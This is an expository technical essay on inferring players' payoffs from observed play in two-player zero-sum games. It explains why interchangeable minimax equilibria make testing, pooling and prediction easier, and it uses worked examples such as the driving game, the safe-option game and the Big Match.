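# Reward Inference in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Problem of Multiple Equilibria

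## Inferring rewards from play, and the problem of several equilibria

Reward inference in games is the problem of using a record of how players act to work out what they want. The observer knows the rules and sees the actions but does not know the payoffs. The problem is also called inverse game theory or multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists potential applications to competing pricing algorithms, attacks on computer networks and freight routing, all settings where rivals' moves are easier to see than their objectives.

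One obstacle to inferring payoffs from behaviour is that a game often has several equilibria, or stable ways of playing it. Players with identical payoffs can therefore behave quite differently, and an observer usually has to guess which equilibrium they settled on. Several researchers have held that this obstacle disappears in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

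### Games and equilibria

In the simplest games, two players, called row and column, each choose one action from a finite list at the same time, and the game ends. The row player's payoff matrix, A, has a row for each of the row player's actions and a column for each of the column player's. Each entry is the row player's payoff for that pair of actions. The column player's payoffs form a matrix B of the same shape.

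In matching pennies, for instance, each player shows one side of a coin. Row wins 1 from column if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. A player who always shows heads is easy to exploit, so players benefit from randomising. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. A pure strategy is the special case that puts all the probability on one action. If row plays the mixed strategy x and column plays y, row's expected payoff is xᵀAy, the sum of the entries of A, each weighted by the probability of its pair of actions.

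A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by deviating alone. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) proves that every finite game has at least one, provided the players may mix, meaning choose their actions at random. It also shows that in equilibrium a player gives positive probability only to actions that are best responses, which is very useful to an observer. A player who mixes between two actions in equilibrium must therefore be indifferent between them. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium has both players showing heads half the time, and against such an opponent heads and tails both earn 0 on average.

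Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, so B = −A and one matrix describes both players' payoffs. In such a game, a minimax strategy secures the highest payoff a player can guarantee against any opponent. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the highest payoff the row player can guarantee equals the lowest payoff to which the column player can hold the row player. This number is the value of the game. In a general-sum game, A and B have no fixed relation, so the players may have interests in common as well as in conflict.

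A stochastic game, or Markov game, models an interaction that lasts longer than one move. In each state, the players choose actions simultaneously, and their actions together determine the rewards they receive and the probabilities of the next state. Later rewards count for less, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. A policy gives a player's mixed strategy for every state. In *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014) use a toy version of soccer on a grid of 20 squares. It has 800 states, one for each combination of the two players' positions and possession of the ball. With their discount factor of 0.9, a goal ten moves away is worth about a third of a goal now. Inferring rewards is harder in a stochastic game than in a one-move game because a player may choose an action for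 the state it leads to rather than for an immediate reward.

### Inverse reinforcement learning with one agent

A stochastic game with a single agent is a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions. Reinforcement learning starts from the reward function, which assigns a reward to each state and action, and looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function that would make observed behaviour optimal.

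An observed policy is always optimal under more than one reward function. In an early and influential paper, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal, and identified the size of this set, which they called "degeneracy", as the key issue. The simplest member of the set is the reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. Less trivial members are also easy to produce, since doubling every reward leaves the agent's best choices unchanged.

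This problem is ill-posed because many rewards fit the evidence, and more data cannot resolve the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) state in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the reward is not identifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. One response is to pick a single reward by some further criterion. Ng and Russell prefer rewards that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives, and Bayesian methods rely on a prior belief about which rewards are plausible. Another response is to report the whole set of rewards that fit the evidence.

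Just as many rewards can fit one behaviour, one reward may have several optimal policies. This causes little trouble with a single agent. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024) point out in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that all of those policies achieve the same value. For example, two commuters who want the same thing may take different routes to work, but only if the routes are equally good.

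### What changes with two agents

With a second agent, it is no longer clear what "optimal" means. Whether heads is a good choice in matching pennies depends on what the opponent will do, and the opponent is in the same position. Lin and colleagues take this point from Hu and Wellman's earlier work on learning in games and replace optimality with an equilibrium concept. The observer assumes that the players are in equilibrium, and the feasible reward set contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour is an equilibrium. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) notes that the zero payoff matrix is compatible with any equilibrium, so the old degeneracy remains.

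The new problem is that one set of payoffs can have several equilibria, some better than others. Nash gave an example without a story, but its payoffs fit two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise they collide.

| Payoffs (row driver, column driver) | Column keeps left | Column keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Row keeps left | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |
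| Row keeps right | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |

The game has three equilibria: both drivers keep left, both keep right, or each tosses a fair coin. Each driver gets 1 in the two pure equilibria. In the coin-tossing equilibrium, each driver's expected payoff is −4.5 because they collide half the time, yet neither can do better by deviating alone.

Suppose an observer visits two towns, one where everybody drives on the left and one where everybody drives on the right. The payoffs in the two towns are identical, so they can't explain the difference. To explain it, the observer needs a theory of equilibrium selection, whether based on law, custom or how drivers learn. Nash offered no such theory. He called this game "unsolvable" and, for a related game with two pure equilibria whose payoffs are (1, 2) and (2, 1), reported only that "empirical tests" showed a tendency toward the first.

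Several equilibria also make the old degeneracy worse. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters must cooperate to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose the observer sees both hunt stag. Freihaut and Ramponi point out that this constrains only one comparison per hunter. If the partner hunts stag, the payoff from hunting stag must be at least as high as the payoff from hunting hare. The other payoffs can be anything. The feasible set therefore includes games in which it is an equilibrium for one hunter to hunt stag while the other hunts hare, which is not an equilibrium in the original game. A single-agent observer may also recover a degenerate reward, but that reward will not create new strategic behaviour.

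### Where equilibrium selection can enter an inference

An observer can make an assumption about equilibrium selection at three points: when testing whether a reward explains the observed strategies, when assigning a probability to the data, and when predicting from the inferred reward. In a given class of games, the result may depend on that assumption at one point but not at another.

The test is the least demanding. If the observer knows the strategies x and y, a candidate matrix A passes for the row player when no single action earns more against y than x does, which means (Ay)ᵢ ≤ xᵀAy for every action i. A similar condition covers the column player. Both conditions are linear in the unknown payoffs, and Barbara and colleagues use conditions of this form to define the feasible set in both zero-sum and general-sum games. The test includes no selection rule, so the true payoffs of the driving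 game pass it in both the left-hand and right-hand towns.

Equilibrium selection affects the test only if the observer assumes more than equilibrium play. Suppose passing on the right gave each driver a payoff of 2 instead of 1. A town that keeps left would still be in equilibrium, but an observer who assumes that drivers always reach the equilibrium with the highest total payoff would wrongly rule out the true payoffs. In *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lin, Adams and Beling (2018) build methods for five solution concepts, including this one. They acknowledge that the observer must know the players' solution concept in advance, because it cannot be inferred from the players' actions.

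Assigning a probability to the data is harder. A Bayesian observer needs a likelihood, the probability of the observed play under each candidate reward, and where a reward supports several equilibria, the likelihood depends on how the players choose among them. Suppose the observer sees two drivers keep left and is weighing two candidates, equally plausible beforehand. One is the driving game above, with its three equilibria. The other is a game in which keeping left is the better choice whatever the other driver does, so it has only one equilibrium. If players pick an equilibrium uniformly at random, the pair in the driving game has a 1/3 chance of being in the keep-left equilibrium and a 1/3 chance of being in the coin-tossing one, where both drivers end up on the left one time in four. The observation then has probability 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12 under the driving game and 1 under the alternative,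 so the alternative is 2.4 times as likely. If players of the driving game always settle on the left, the two candidates remain equally likely. If they always settle on the right, the observation rules out the driving game. Because of this dependence on the selection rule, Lin, Adams and Beling find it unclear how to specify a likelihood for general-sum games.

Pooling data from many matches can also mislead the observer. Suppose 100 pairs of drivers have the payoffs in the table, and 70 pairs keep left while 30 keep right. An observer who pools the records will conclude that each driver keeps left with probability 0.7. Against such a driver, keeping left earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3, and keeping right earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−10) = −6.7. Drivers would therefore never choose to keep right, so the pooled behaviour is not an equilibrium under the true payoffs. To make it one, the observer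 has to choose payoffs that leave drivers indifferent between left and right. With the other payoffs held fixed, passing on the right must be worth about 15.7 to each driver. The observer would then believe that drivers greatly prefer the right, even though most of them keep left. Barbara and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every sample comes from the same pair of strategies. Without such an assumption, the observer must model the 70:30 split itself, which is a selection mechanism.

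Even an observer who has inferred the rewards perfectly needs a rule for selecting among equilibria to predict play. Someone who knows the exact payoffs of the driving game still does not know which side of the road to take when entering a third town.

Predictions can also fail because the data leave the relevant payoffs undetermined, and such failures are easily mistaken for selection problems. Against a fixed opponent strategy, a player's behaviour depends only on each action's average payoff. No amount of data from such play can distinguish two payoff matrices with the same averages, even though they can imply different responses once the opponent changes strategy. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove a version of this for games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. In some of these games, no method that observes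 the follower's responses to only one fixed strategy can guarantee, with probability above one half, that the leader's eventual loss will fall below a certain positive level. The follower in their model always has exactly one best response, so selection does not cause this failure.

### The claim for zero-sum games

There is reason to expect multiple equilibria to cause less trouble in zero-sum games. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, observed that any two equilibria of a two-person zero-sum game give the players the same expected payoffs, "but this need not occur in general". Nash's 1951 paper added that equilibria in these games are interchangeable, meaning that player 1's strategy from one equilibrium and player 2's strategy from another also form an equilibrium. The driving game has neither property. Its equilibria give payoffs of 1 or −4.5, and a driver from the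 left-hand town crashes when meeting one from the right-hand town.

Lin, Beling and Cogill developed the first method for inferring rewards in zero-sum stochastic games. They presented an earlier formulation at a conference in 2013 and published the journal version, *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games*, in 2018. They assume that the players follow minimax strategies and, where several exist, pick one uniformly at random. They then assume that only one exists for every reward of interest, so the players have no choice to make. In their closing discussion, they describe equilibrium selection as a difficulty of general-sum games, where equilibria can differ in value and the assumed selection mechanism affects which rewards the observer recovers.

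Two versions of the claim appeared later in 2018. Lin, Adams and Beling wrote of a "uniqueness property of the minimax equilibrium" in zero-sum games that does not carry over to general-sum ones. Taken literally, this is too strong, since only the value is unique. Wang and Klabjan (2018), in *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, more carefully acknowledged that a zero-sum game may have many equilibria, but wrote that this poses no "extra issues" because the value of the game is unique in every state.

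The value of a zero-sum game is an expected payoff, but an observer records actions, which can differ between equilibria even though the value is the same. For example, if all the payoffs are zero, every pair of strategies is an equilibrium with value 0. One row player may take the first action every time, while another chooses at random.

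## Why the equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game are interchangeable

If the two players of a zero-sum game follow different equilibria, their strategies still form an equilibrium together, unlike the two towns' driving habits. Each player has a set of minimax strategies that depends only on the payoff matrix, and any minimax strategy of the row player forms an equilibrium with any minimax strategy of the column player.

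### The minimax theorem

Suppose the row player announces a mixed strategy p before the column player chooses. The vector Aᵀp lists row's expected payoff against each of column's actions, and column will pick the action with the smallest entry. Row's best announcement maximizes that entry, which puts a floor under row's payoff. If column announces a strategy q first instead, the vector Aq lists row's expected payoff from each of row's actions. Row will pick the action with the largest entry, so column's best announcement minimizes that entry, which puts a ceiling on row's payoff. The floor can't be above the ceiling, but with pure strategies it is often below. In matching pennies, a player who announces heads or tails is sure to lose, so the floor is −1 and the ceiling is 1.

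Von Neumann proved in 1928 that mixed strategies close this gap in every finite game. Sorin (2022), in *Value and equilibrium*, gives an equivalent statement. If row could earn at least *a* against each of column's strategies by seeing the strategy first and replying to it, then row also has a single strategy that earns at least *a* against all of them.

The theorem can take the form of a list of linear conditions. For every payoff matrix A there are a strategy p for row, a strategy q for column and a number V such that

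Aᵀp ≥ V and Aq ≤ V in every entry.

The first condition means that row earns at least V by playing p, whatever column does. The second means that column holds row to at most V by playing q, whatever row does. Any p, q and V that satisfy both conditions therefore solve the game, and V is its value. Only one number can meet both conditions, because column cannot hold row below an amount that row can guarantee. Game theorists also call minimax strategies "optimal", and the word has that meaning here.

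Checking a proposed solution therefore requires only one inequality for each action of each player. Lin and colleagues have the observer use the same inequalities to test a candidate payoff matrix.

Proving that a solution always exists is harder. According to Sorin, von Neumann proved it by finding a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, and in 1938 Ville gave the first proof based on separating convex sets. Later proofs use linear programming, or a process in which each player repeatedly plays a best reply to the opponent's average past play. Existence also follows quickly from Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium. Take an equilibrium (p, q) and let V be row's payoff in it. Column cannot gain by deviating, and because the game is zero-sum, none of column's actions gives row less than V against p, so Aᵀp ≥ V. Row cannot gain by deviating either, so Aq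 ≤ V. Nash remarked in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* that for two-person zero-sum games the minimax theorem and the existence of an equilibrium are equivalent.

### Equal values, free recombination and averaging

The short proof also shows that every equilibrium satisfies the linear conditions when V is replaced by that equilibrium's payoff. Only the value of the game can satisfy these conditions, so all equilibria have the same payoff and all their strategies are optimal.

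Conversely, any optimal strategy p for row and any optimal strategy q for column form an equilibrium, even if they come from different equilibria. Row's payoff is at least the game's value V because p is optimal and at most V because q is optimal, so it is exactly V. Row cannot do better against q, which holds every row action to at most V, and column cannot do better against p, which guarantees row at least V. Equilibria are therefore interchangeable, meaning that if (p, q) and (p′, q′) are equilibria, so are (p, q′) and (p′, q).

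One step of the argument requires the players' interests to be strictly opposed. In that step, the column player cannot gain by changing strategy, so the row player cannot lose from the change. This inference fails in the driving game because a driver who switches sides hurts both drivers.

Optimal strategies can also be averaged. If p and p′ are both optimal and w is a weight between 0 and 1, then

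Aᵀ(wp + (1 − w)p′) ≥ wV + (1 − w)V = V,

so the mixture is optimal as well. In other words, each player's optimal strategies form a convex set. A player with two optimal strategies therefore has a whole continuum of them. This contradicts a remark by Lin and colleagues, who write that when the minimax solution is not unique there are a "countable" number of solutions. A uniform choice among them has to be a density over a continuum, which gives each individual solution a probability of zero.

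In the 1951 paper, Nash called a game "solvable" if its equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that every combination of the players' equilibrium strategies is also an equilibrium. He described each player's equilibrium strategies as the weighted averages of finitely many corner strategies, so a finite list of corners for each player describes all the equilibria, even if there are infinitely many.

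The equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game are interchangeable and all have the same value, but the first property does not imply the second. In another of Nash's examples, each player's action determines only the other player's payoff, which is either 0 or 1. Neither player can gain by deviating, so every pair of strategies is an equilibrium and the equilibria are interchangeable. Yet each player's equilibrium payoff can be anything from 0 to 1.

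### The safe-option game

The safe-option game is matching pennies with a third action for the row player, sitting out the round, which always gives a payoff of 0. This addition creates many equilibria.

| Row's payoff | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row shows heads | 1 | −1 |
| Row shows tails | −1 | 1 |
| Row plays safe | 0 | 0 |

Suppose row shows heads with probability a and tails with probability b, and otherwise plays safe. Row's expected payoff is a − b if column shows heads and b − a if column shows tails. One of these is negative unless a = b, in which case both are 0. So row can guarantee at most 0, and the optimal strategies are (t, t, 1 − 2t) for every t from 0 to 1/2. Row always plays safe when t = 0 and tosses a fair coin to choose between heads and tails when t = 1/2.

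Suppose column shows heads with probability h. Row's three actions then give row expected payoffs of 2h − 1, 1 − 2h and 0. Column can keep all three from exceeding 0 only by choosing h = 1/2, so the value is 0 and (1/2, 1/2) is column's only optimal strategy.

Each equilibrium pairs one of row's optimal strategies with column's fair coin flip, and the payoff is always 0. The equal mix of always playing safe and never playing safe is (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), which is the optimal strategy with t = 1/4, as the averaging property requires. Interchangeability holds almost trivially here, because column plays the same strategy in every equilibrium.

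Interchangeability is less trivial if column can sit out as well, so that the round pays 0 whenever either player sits out. Column's optimal strategies are then (s, s, 1 − 2s) for any s from 0 to 1/2, and every choice of t forms an equilibrium with every choice of s. In one equilibrium both players always sit out, and in another both always toss coins. Combining one player's strategy from the first with the other player's strategy from the second gives an equilibrium in which one player always tosses a coin while the other always sits out.

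A best response to an optimal strategy is not necessarily optimal itself. In the safe-option game, every strategy of row's earns 0 against column's fair coin, including always showing heads. But always showing heads is not optimal, because column could switch to tails and win every round. Nash called a solvable game "strongly solvable" if, whenever a player in equilibrium switches to another strategy with the same payoff, the result is also an equilibrium. A zero-sum game can be strongly solvable only if it has an equilibrium in pure strategies, which the safe-option game lacks.

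A small change in the payoffs can change which player has more than one optimal strategy. If the safe action always pays 0.2 instead of 0, the value of the game rises to 0.2 and row's only optimal strategy is to play safe every time. Showing heads with any probability from 0.4 to 0.6 is then optimal for column, because it keeps the expected payoff of row's other two actions at or below 0.2.

Sorin writes that questions of equilibrium selection are "trivial or vacuous" when applied to the value of a zero-sum game. Selection is still a substantive question for the strategies, because the safe-option game does not determine t.

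### Stochastic games

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, showed how to reduce a discounted stochastic game to a collection of one-move games. Suppose somebody has already worked out a number v(s) for what it is worth to row to be in each state s. In state s, row's action a and column's action b then have a total worth of

r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′),

where r is row's reward, γ is the discount factor, P gives the probability of each next state s′, and the sum runs over the next states. These totals form an ordinary payoff matrix for state s, the matrix game of continuation values. The numbers are consistent if v(s) equals the value of this matrix game in every state.

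Shapley's theorem implies that exactly one set of numbers, v\*, is consistent. Vrieze (1987), in *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces*, proves this by starting from any guess v and replacing each v(s) with the value of the matrix game that v produces. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, their matrices differ by at most γd in every entry. The values of those matrices also differ by at most γd, because a strategy that guarantees V in one matrix guarantees at least V − γd in the other. Each round of replacement therefore multiplies the largest difference between the guesses by at most γ. Replacement leaves a consistent set unchanged, so two different consistent sets could not get closer together. There can therefore be only one, and repeated replacement converges to it from any starting point. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce any initial error by at least 99%.

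*A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) gives an example in which future payoffs change how the players act. Row chooses top or bottom and column chooses left or right. Top-left gives row 0 and the players choose again. Top-right and bottom-left both give row 1 now and in every later round, while bottom-right gives row 0 forever. If the game ended after one round, both players would choose each action with probability 1/2 and the value would be 1/2. Suppose instead that the game continues with γ = 0.9, and that payoffs are scaled so that 1 in every round is worth 1 in total. Top-left is then worth 0.9v, because it gives row another chance, and the matrix game has rows (0.9v, 1) and (1, 0). Its value is 1/(2 − 0.9v), and setting this equal to v gives v ≈ 0.76. Row now chooses top with probability 0.76, although the immediate payoffs favour neither action.

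The matrix games also determine which stationary policies are optimal. A stationary policy plays the same mixed strategy whenever the game returns to a given state. It is optimal from every starting state if and only if, in every state, its strategy is optimal in the matrix game built from v\*. Vrieze proves both directions in *Relations between the game parameters, value, and optimal strategy spaces*, drawing on Vrieze and Tijs (1980). The arguments below are simplified versions of those proofs.

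If row plays an optimal strategy of the matrix game in each state, then whatever column does in state s, row's reward plus γ times v\* of the next state has expectation at least v\*(s). Applying this bound at each of the first T moves from a starting state s shows that the discounted rewards so far plus γᵀ times v\* of the current state have expectation at least v\*(s). The last term vanishes as T grows, so row guarantees v\*(s), even against a column player who adapts to the whole history of play. By the same reasoning, column can hold row to v\*(s) by playing an optimal strategy of the matrix game in each state. Therefore v\* is the value of the stochastic game from each starting state, and both policies are optimal.

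For the other direction, suppose that in some state s row's strategy is not optimal in the matrix game. Column then has an action that limits row's total there to v\*(s) − δ for some positive δ. Suppose the game starts in s, and column takes that action once and then plays an optimal policy. From the second move onwards, row can get no more than the value of the state reached, so row's overall payoff is at most v\*(s) − δ. Row's policy therefore does not guarantee v\*(s) from s, so it is not optimal.

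A player can therefore build an optimal stationary policy by choosing an optimal strategy separately in each state. An equilibrium of the stochastic game can combine row's strategy in one state from one equilibrium, row's strategy in another state from a second, and column's strategies from a third. A player can also average optimal strategies in each state, with different weights in different states. Lin and colleagues state the optimality conditions using the payoffs that the observed policies produce instead of v\*. The two versions are equivalent because policies that meet the conditions produce consistent payoffs, and only v\* is consistent. The observer therefore does not need to solve the game.

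This result holds only if the policy is optimal from every state. Suppose the game starts in a state where the column player can either end it with a payoff of 0 or give the row player 5 and continue to one round of matching pennies. A row player who always shows heads in that round still guarantees 0 from the start, because the column player would give up 5 to win back only 1. Starting from the matching-pennies state, however, the same policy guarantees only −1, while choosing heads or tails with equal probability guarantees 0.

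### Players who coordinate through a signal

In the equilibria discussed so far, the players randomise independently. In a correlated equilibrium, a concept due to Aumann, a mediator draws a pair of actions at random and privately tells each player their own action, and neither player can gain by disobeying. A traffic light works this way. In some general-sum games, this coordination can give both players more than any Nash equilibrium does.

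Correlating their actions through a shared signal gains the players nothing in a two-player zero-sum game. The quickest proof covers an even weaker concept, the coarse correlated equilibrium, which requires only that no player would gain by committing to a fixed action before hearing the recommendation. Let A be row's payoff matrix, e row's average payoff, and p and q the overall frequencies with which row and column take each action. Row would not gain by committing to any action, so every entry of Aq is at most e. Column would not gain either, so every entry of Aᵀp is at least e. These are the conditions of the minimax theorem, so e is the value of the game and p and q are optimal. The players could therefore ignore the signal, randomise independently at the same frequencies, and still be in equilibrium. *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*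 (2020) uses this fact to leave correlation out of its analysis of zero-sum games. Seven (2026), in *Correlated optimin*, gives another proof that row's average payoff in every correlated equilibrium of a zero-sum game equals the value.

The signal can still affect what an observer sees. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a mediator always recommends the same randomly chosen move to both players. Every round is a tie, and each player uses each move a third of the time. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play rock knows the opponent was told the same and can win by playing paper.

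Viossat (2003), in *Geometry, Correlated Equilibria and Zero-Sum Games*, proves the stronger result that in a correlated equilibrium, the distribution of column's action given any recommendation row receives is an optimal strategy for column. Row can always ignore the recommendation and guarantee V, so row's expected payoff from obeying must be at least V after every recommendation. The overall average is V, so the expected payoff is exactly V after each one. If column's conditional strategy were not optimal, row would have a reply worth more than V and would disobey.

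In the safe-option game, column's only optimal strategy is to toss a fair coin. Column must do this whatever a mediator tells row, so their choices cannot be correlated. They can be correlated when column can sit out too. The mediator could toss a coin to decide whether to tell both players to sit out or both to play pennies, and their records would show them sitting out in the same rounds. If a zero-sum game has only one Nash equilibrium, that is also its only correlated equilibrium, a result Viossat credits to Forges's *Correlated Equilibrium in Two-Person Zero-Sum Games* (1990).

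### When optimal strategies do not exist

Shapley's theorem depends on discounting. Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that every finite two-player zero-sum stochastic game still has a value if players care only about their average payoff over an endless game, but one player may then have no optimal strategy. The standard example is the Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957. Each day the column player chooses left or right, while the row player chooses whether to wait or stop.

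| Row's payoff | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row waits | 0 today, then play again | 1 today, then play again |
| Row stops | 1 every day from now on | 0 every day from now on |

Column can hold row to an average of 1/2 by tossing a fair coin every day, but no stationary strategy guarantees row more than 0. If row stops with the same positive probability each day, column can play right until row stops, and row then gets 0 forever. If row never stops, column can play left forever, and row again gets 0.

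With discounting, row does have an optimal stationary strategy, which is to stop each day with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ). This is 1/11 when γ = 0.9 and 1/101 when γ = 0.99. As the players become more patient, the probability falls towards 0, and in the limit row never stops, a strategy that column beats by always playing left.

Row can do better by keeping track of column's past choices. Blackwell and Ferguson (1968) found strategies that guarantee an average as close to 1/2 as row likes. In Renault's version, row stops with probability 1/(m + M + 1)², where m is the number of days column has played right minus the number of days column has played left, and M is a large fixed number. Playing left often keeps row's payoffs low but makes row more likely to stop, and stopping while column plays left earns row 1 forever. But Vrieze reports that Blackwell and Ferguson showed that row has no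 optimal strategy. The Big Match therefore has a value of 1/2 but no equilibrium, so it has no equilibrium strategies to recombine.

A game may not even have a value under some less common ways of evaluating an endless stream of payoffs. In *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges*, Neyman (2026) constructs an evaluation under which row cannot guarantee any positive payoff while column cannot hold row below 1/2. However, Neyman notes that both players have stationary optimal strategies for the average payoff in several classes of games, including those with perfect information and those where one player controls all the transitions. The argument for recombining equilibria applies unchanged to these games, since it needs only a strategy for each player that guarantees the value.

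## What interchangeability settles for the observer and what it leaves unknown

As the driving game showed, an observer who knows both players' full strategies can test a candidate reward in any game without assuming which equilibrium the players select. This test therefore does not depend on the game being zero-sum, although researchers usually credit zero-sum games with removing the problem of equilibrium selection from reward inference.

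The conditions in this test are linear in the payoffs, and they stay linear in stochastic games. A player's expected payoff there is a weighted sum of the rewards, and the weight on each reward is the expected number of times the player collects it, with later times discounted. Freihaut and Ramponi prove the linear condition for any number of players, extending a two-player result of Lin, Adams and Beling. A reward R for one player is consistent with the observed joint policy π if and only if

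(π − π̃)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state, for every π̃ in which that player switches to a single action while the others carry on as before. Here P contains the transition probabilities and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γPπ)⁻¹R lists the player's total discounted payoff from each state and combination of actions. Multiplying it by π averages these totals over the observed play, and multiplying it by π̃ averages them over the play after the switch. The observer knows everything in the formula except R.

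In every game, zero-sum or not, the rewards that explain a known pair of strategies form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two such rewards also explains the strategies. Zero-sum structure starts to help when the observer has seen only one player, has records from several matches, or wants to forecast payoffs from the inferred reward.

### What zero-sum structure adds

In a zero-sum game, the observer can test each player's strategy separately. A strategy p for row is consistent with a payoff matrix A if the lowest entry of Aᵀp equals the value of A. The observer can compute that value by linear programming without knowing column's strategy. If p passes this test and column's strategy passes the matching one, the two strategies form an equilibrium. Separate tests don't work in the driving game, which isn't zero-sum. Keeping left and keeping right each belong to an equilibrium,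 so both drivers would pass even if one kept left and the other kept right, which is not an equilibrium.

Testing one player alone can make the feasible set nonconvex. Suppose the observer of the safe-option game sees only that row always plays safe, and knows that the payoff for this is 0. One candidate matrix gives row a payoff of 3 when both players show heads, and −1 whenever row shows a coin in any other case. Playing safe is optimal under this matrix because column can always show tails. A second candidate gives row a payoff of 3 when row shows heads and column shows tails, and −1 in the other cases where row shows a coin. Playing safe is optimal here too, because column can always show heads. But the average of the two matrices gives row a payoff of 1 for showing heads whatever column does, so playing safe is no longer optimal. If the observer also knows column's strategy, the conditions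 become linear again.

The two players' records can also come from different matches. An observer might have watched the row player in one match and the column player in another, each against someone else, with a different equilibrium played in each match. Because equilibria are interchangeable, the observer can still combine the records and apply the linear conditions. In a stochastic game where the players' policies are optimal from every state, even the records for different states can come from different matches.

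This works only if the payoffs are the same in every match and each player uses an optimal strategy. A best response to one particular opponent is not enough. In the safe-option game, a row player who always shows heads is best responding to a column player who tosses a fair coin, but an observer who combined their records would wrongly reject the true payoffs.

Pooling is safe because an average of optimal strategies is also optimal. Suppose the observer records 100 matches of the safe-option game. In 60 of them row always tosses a coin (t = 1/2), and in the other 40 row always plays safe (t = 0). If all the matches are equally long, the pooled record shows heads 30% of the time, tails 30% and safe 40%. This is the optimal strategy with t = 0.3, so the true payoffs still pass the test, even though no row player used that strategy. In general-sum games, pooling can create behaviour that is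 not an equilibrium, as with the drivers from the two towns.

In a stochastic game, the observer can pool the records separately for each state. Matches that visit a state more often get more weight there, but this does no harm because an average of optimal strategies is still optimal when the weights differ between states.

The observer should, however, pool each player's actions separately and not treat the joint record as evidence of coordination. In the version of the game where column can also sit out, if both players sit out every round in half of the matches and toss coins every round in the other half, the pooled record shows them sitting out in exactly the same rounds. They appear to follow a shared signal, although they act independently within each match. Each player's own frequencies still form an optimal strategy.

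Zero-sum structure also simplifies prediction. Every equilibrium of a zero-sum game has the same value, so an observer who has settled on a payoff matrix can forecast the players' average winnings without knowing which equilibrium they will play. No such forecast is possible in the driving game. The forecast still depends on the inferred matrix being accurate, and the players' strategies do not determine the value. For example, adding 5 to every payoff raises the value by 5 and leaves the optimal strategies unchanged.

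### How much the observer learns depends on the equilibrium

Under these conditions, equilibrium selection cannot make an observer of a zero-sum game reject the true payoffs, but it can affect how many false candidates the observer can reject. The safe-option game is small enough to calculate this effect exactly. The following calculation is original and uses only the minimax inequalities.

Suppose the observer knows that the game is zero-sum but knows none of the six entries of row's payoff matrix. Column tosses a fair coin, and row plays (t, t, 1 − 2t). We can replace the two payoffs of each of row's actions with m, their average against a fair coin, and d, the payoff when column shows heads minus the payoff when column shows tails. The subscripts h, t and s stand for heads, tails and safe. In the true game, all three averages are 0, and the differences are 2 for heads, −2 for tails and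 0 for safe.

Row is playing against a fair coin, so every action that row uses must have the highest average payoff. Column uses both sides of the coin, so column must be indifferent between them. This requires row's expected payoff to be the same against heads as against tails, which means

t·dₕ + t·dₜ + (1 − 2t)·dₛ = 0.

Each independent equation reduces the dimension of the feasible set by one, while an inequality removes part of the set without changing its dimension.

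| Row's observed strategy | Condition on the averages | Condition on the differences | Dimension of the feasible set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tosses a coin (t = 1/2) | mₕ = mₜ, and mₛ is no higher | dₕ + dₜ = 0 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Uses all three actions (0 < t < 1/2) | mₕ = mₜ = mₛ | t(dₕ + dₜ) + (1 − 2t)dₛ = 0 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| Always plays safe (t = 0) | neither mₕ nor mₜ is above mₛ | dₛ = 0 | 6 − 1 = 5 |

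The true payoffs satisfy the conditions in every line of the table. But an observer who happens to see the row player always play safe learns much less than one who sees the row player use all three actions. The first observer learns that the safe action has the same payoff against heads and tails, and gets only an upper limit on the average payoff of each of the other two actions.

The feasible set with the lowest dimension is not contained in the other two, so each equilibrium rules out some candidates that the others allow. Suppose row plays heads and tails a quarter of the time each and safe half the time (t = 1/4). This is consistent with a matrix that pays row 1 if row plays heads or tails and column plays heads, or if row plays safe and column plays tails, and −1 otherwise. That game is equivalent to matching pennies, with row's heads and tails together acting as one side of the penny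 and safe as the other. The matrix is not consistent with a row player who always plays safe, because column would win every round by playing heads, or with one who always tosses a coin to choose between heads and tails, because column would win every round by playing tails.

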